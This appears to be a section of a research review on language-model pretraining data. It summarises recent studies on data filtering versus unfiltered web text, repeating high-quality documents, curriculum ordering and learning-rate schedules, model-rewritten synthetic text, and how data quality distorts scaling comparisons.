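In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, which ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, for as many passes as helped. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, even after training on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

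Even adding junk text on purpose did little lasting harm. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model ended up better than it did without them, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the normal text eight to one. That run was still improving when it stopped. A model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about Paris and France that the two words go together. False statements would be more harmful, but a small search of Common Crawl found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answers to exam questions as contradicting them.

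Unfiltered text needs a lot of compute to outperform filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten passes through the largest. Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to all 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations, though their samples were at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 2,000 times less, and expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

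Lighter filters should pay off much sooner. In the study of benchmark matching, the best share of the text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ operations to the top 30% at 10²³. The fitted formula is:

percentage to keep = 0.00004 × (operations)^0.25

Taken literally, the formula puts the best share at 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the largest current runs use. This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues' prediction, because the collection had already been cleaned and deduplicated once. The formula may also fail near 100%, and the best share rises much more slowly when developers train a model of fixed size on extra text, as they often do to get a model that is cheaper to run. A frontier lab may therefore do best with a broad but cleaned collection that is much smaller than all the available text.

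### The case for reading good text again

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) defend strict filtering in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared ten passes through part of DCLM-Baseline with one pass through a RefinedWeb collection ten times as large, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. Ten passes through the DCLM-Baseline data gave better benchmark scores at every compute budget they tested.

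This result required increasing weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and so discourages memorization. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens, scored 0.489 after ten passes with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. A single pass through enough new DCLM-Baseline text gave 0.550. Repetition still lowered the score, but by less than the better text raised it.

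This conflicts with Mohri and colleagues' result less than it seems, because Fang and colleagues fixed the number of tokens and used benchmarks, while Mohri and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that training on each collection could reach, however much compute that took. Fang and colleagues also expect their result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, because a few passes through the larger collection would then beat a great many through the smaller one. The best filter therefore depends on how much compute a developer has for each available token.

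Developers can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues got good results by copying the best documents up to four times and keeping one copy of weaker ones. But Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that repeating part of a collection does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats.

### Does the order of the text matter?

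Sorting pretraining text from easy to hard has helped mainly small models. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They trained every model of a given size on the same passages, either in random order or sorted by a measure of difficulty, such as the age at which people learn the words or how varied the verbs are.

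When the text was in random order, the smallest models' loss began to rise late in training. Sorting the text largely prevented the associated instability, but the benefit had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million parameters. On grammar tests, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about nine points on average, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another by about 14 points. These effects may not come from difficulty, because sorting also changed when the models saw different subjects. For example, sorting by word frequency put much of the program code near the beginning.

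Other studies are more positive. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that starting with text ordered from easy to hard, then switching to random order, can improve results. But its main runs used only 10 or 20 billion tokens, so the benefit may be an early lead that disappears with more training. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated effect on the model's training. With limited text, this beat random order by up to 4.6 percentage points for Llama-type models. None of these experiments shows a large benefit for a frontier model.

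Many developers already use a different kind of ordering, in which they save selected text, often mathematics and code, for a late stage called mid-training. Whether this works depends on the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the model's weights settle, but the model then learns less from the text they saved for last.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model read 200 billion tokens of web text, then another 21 billion that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model predicted mathematics better if the mathematics came earlier, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked better. The best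 results came from keeping the rate high until the last 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematics, then lowering it.

Two other studies support this. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes adding more curated text to the last 10% of training. This gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tried high-quality text in different tenths of the training run and found that the last tenth wasn't always best. It also reports that predicting the best place for this text helped improve a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

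So a developer could add excellent text and see little improvement because the model read it at the wrong point in training. Such a result would be weak evidence about the quality of the text.

### Text written by models

If good text is scarce, developers can have a model rewrite real web pages in a clearer style or write new material, such as textbook chapters.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested rewritten web pages and textbook-style synthetic text on models with a billion parameters. Synthetic text alone was not significantly better than ordinary web text, but mixing it with web text worked much better than using it alone. Rewritten pages worked about equally well whether they made up a third or two-thirds of the mix. A mix with one-third textbook-style text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did worse than web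 text alone.

A likely reason is coverage. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) warns that synthetic text may not cover the full range of real text. A rewritten page keeps the original's subject and facts, including unusual ones. A model writing a textbook from scratch tends to produce common material, so a training set with a large share of such text can lack the rarer material that makes a big collection useful.

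Developers already rewrite web text on a large scale. Nemotron-CC, a public collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that models produced by rephrasing web pages. The best pages appear in five styles, which repeats good text without repeating its exact words. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text, but they consider its value crucial to whether pretraining can keep improving, because there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed stock of pages.

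### What a token count leaves out

The scaling laws count all tokens as equally useful. This works within one experiment, where every model trains on the same kind of text, but it can mislead people who compare models from different years.

Suppose a developer uses 100 times the compute of an earlier model and switches to text that gives a fourfold gain in efficiency. The new model performs as though it had been trained with 400 times the compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, the better text supplied about 23% of the improvement. With the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han found, the share would be 35%. Someone who saw only the parameter and token counts would credit the whole improvement to scale.

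This is relevant to the history of the leading models, whose developers changed their pretraining text and their computing budgets together. But nobody has published a comparison like Patel and Han's for those models, and the evidence on filtering suggests that selecting text would help them less.

The results count against the claim that more parameters and more tokens explain most of the improvement in base models, but they fit the broader claim that better pretraining does. They offer less support for the shaped-training view, because the largest gains came from choosing useful text. Ordering text by difficulty, the closest equivalent to shaped difficulty in RL, did little for larger models. The best filters also became looser as compute grew, as the Bitter Lesson would predict. Better text can replace a great deal of extra text in a small run, but a large run needs so much text that a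 developer who filters too strictly runs out.
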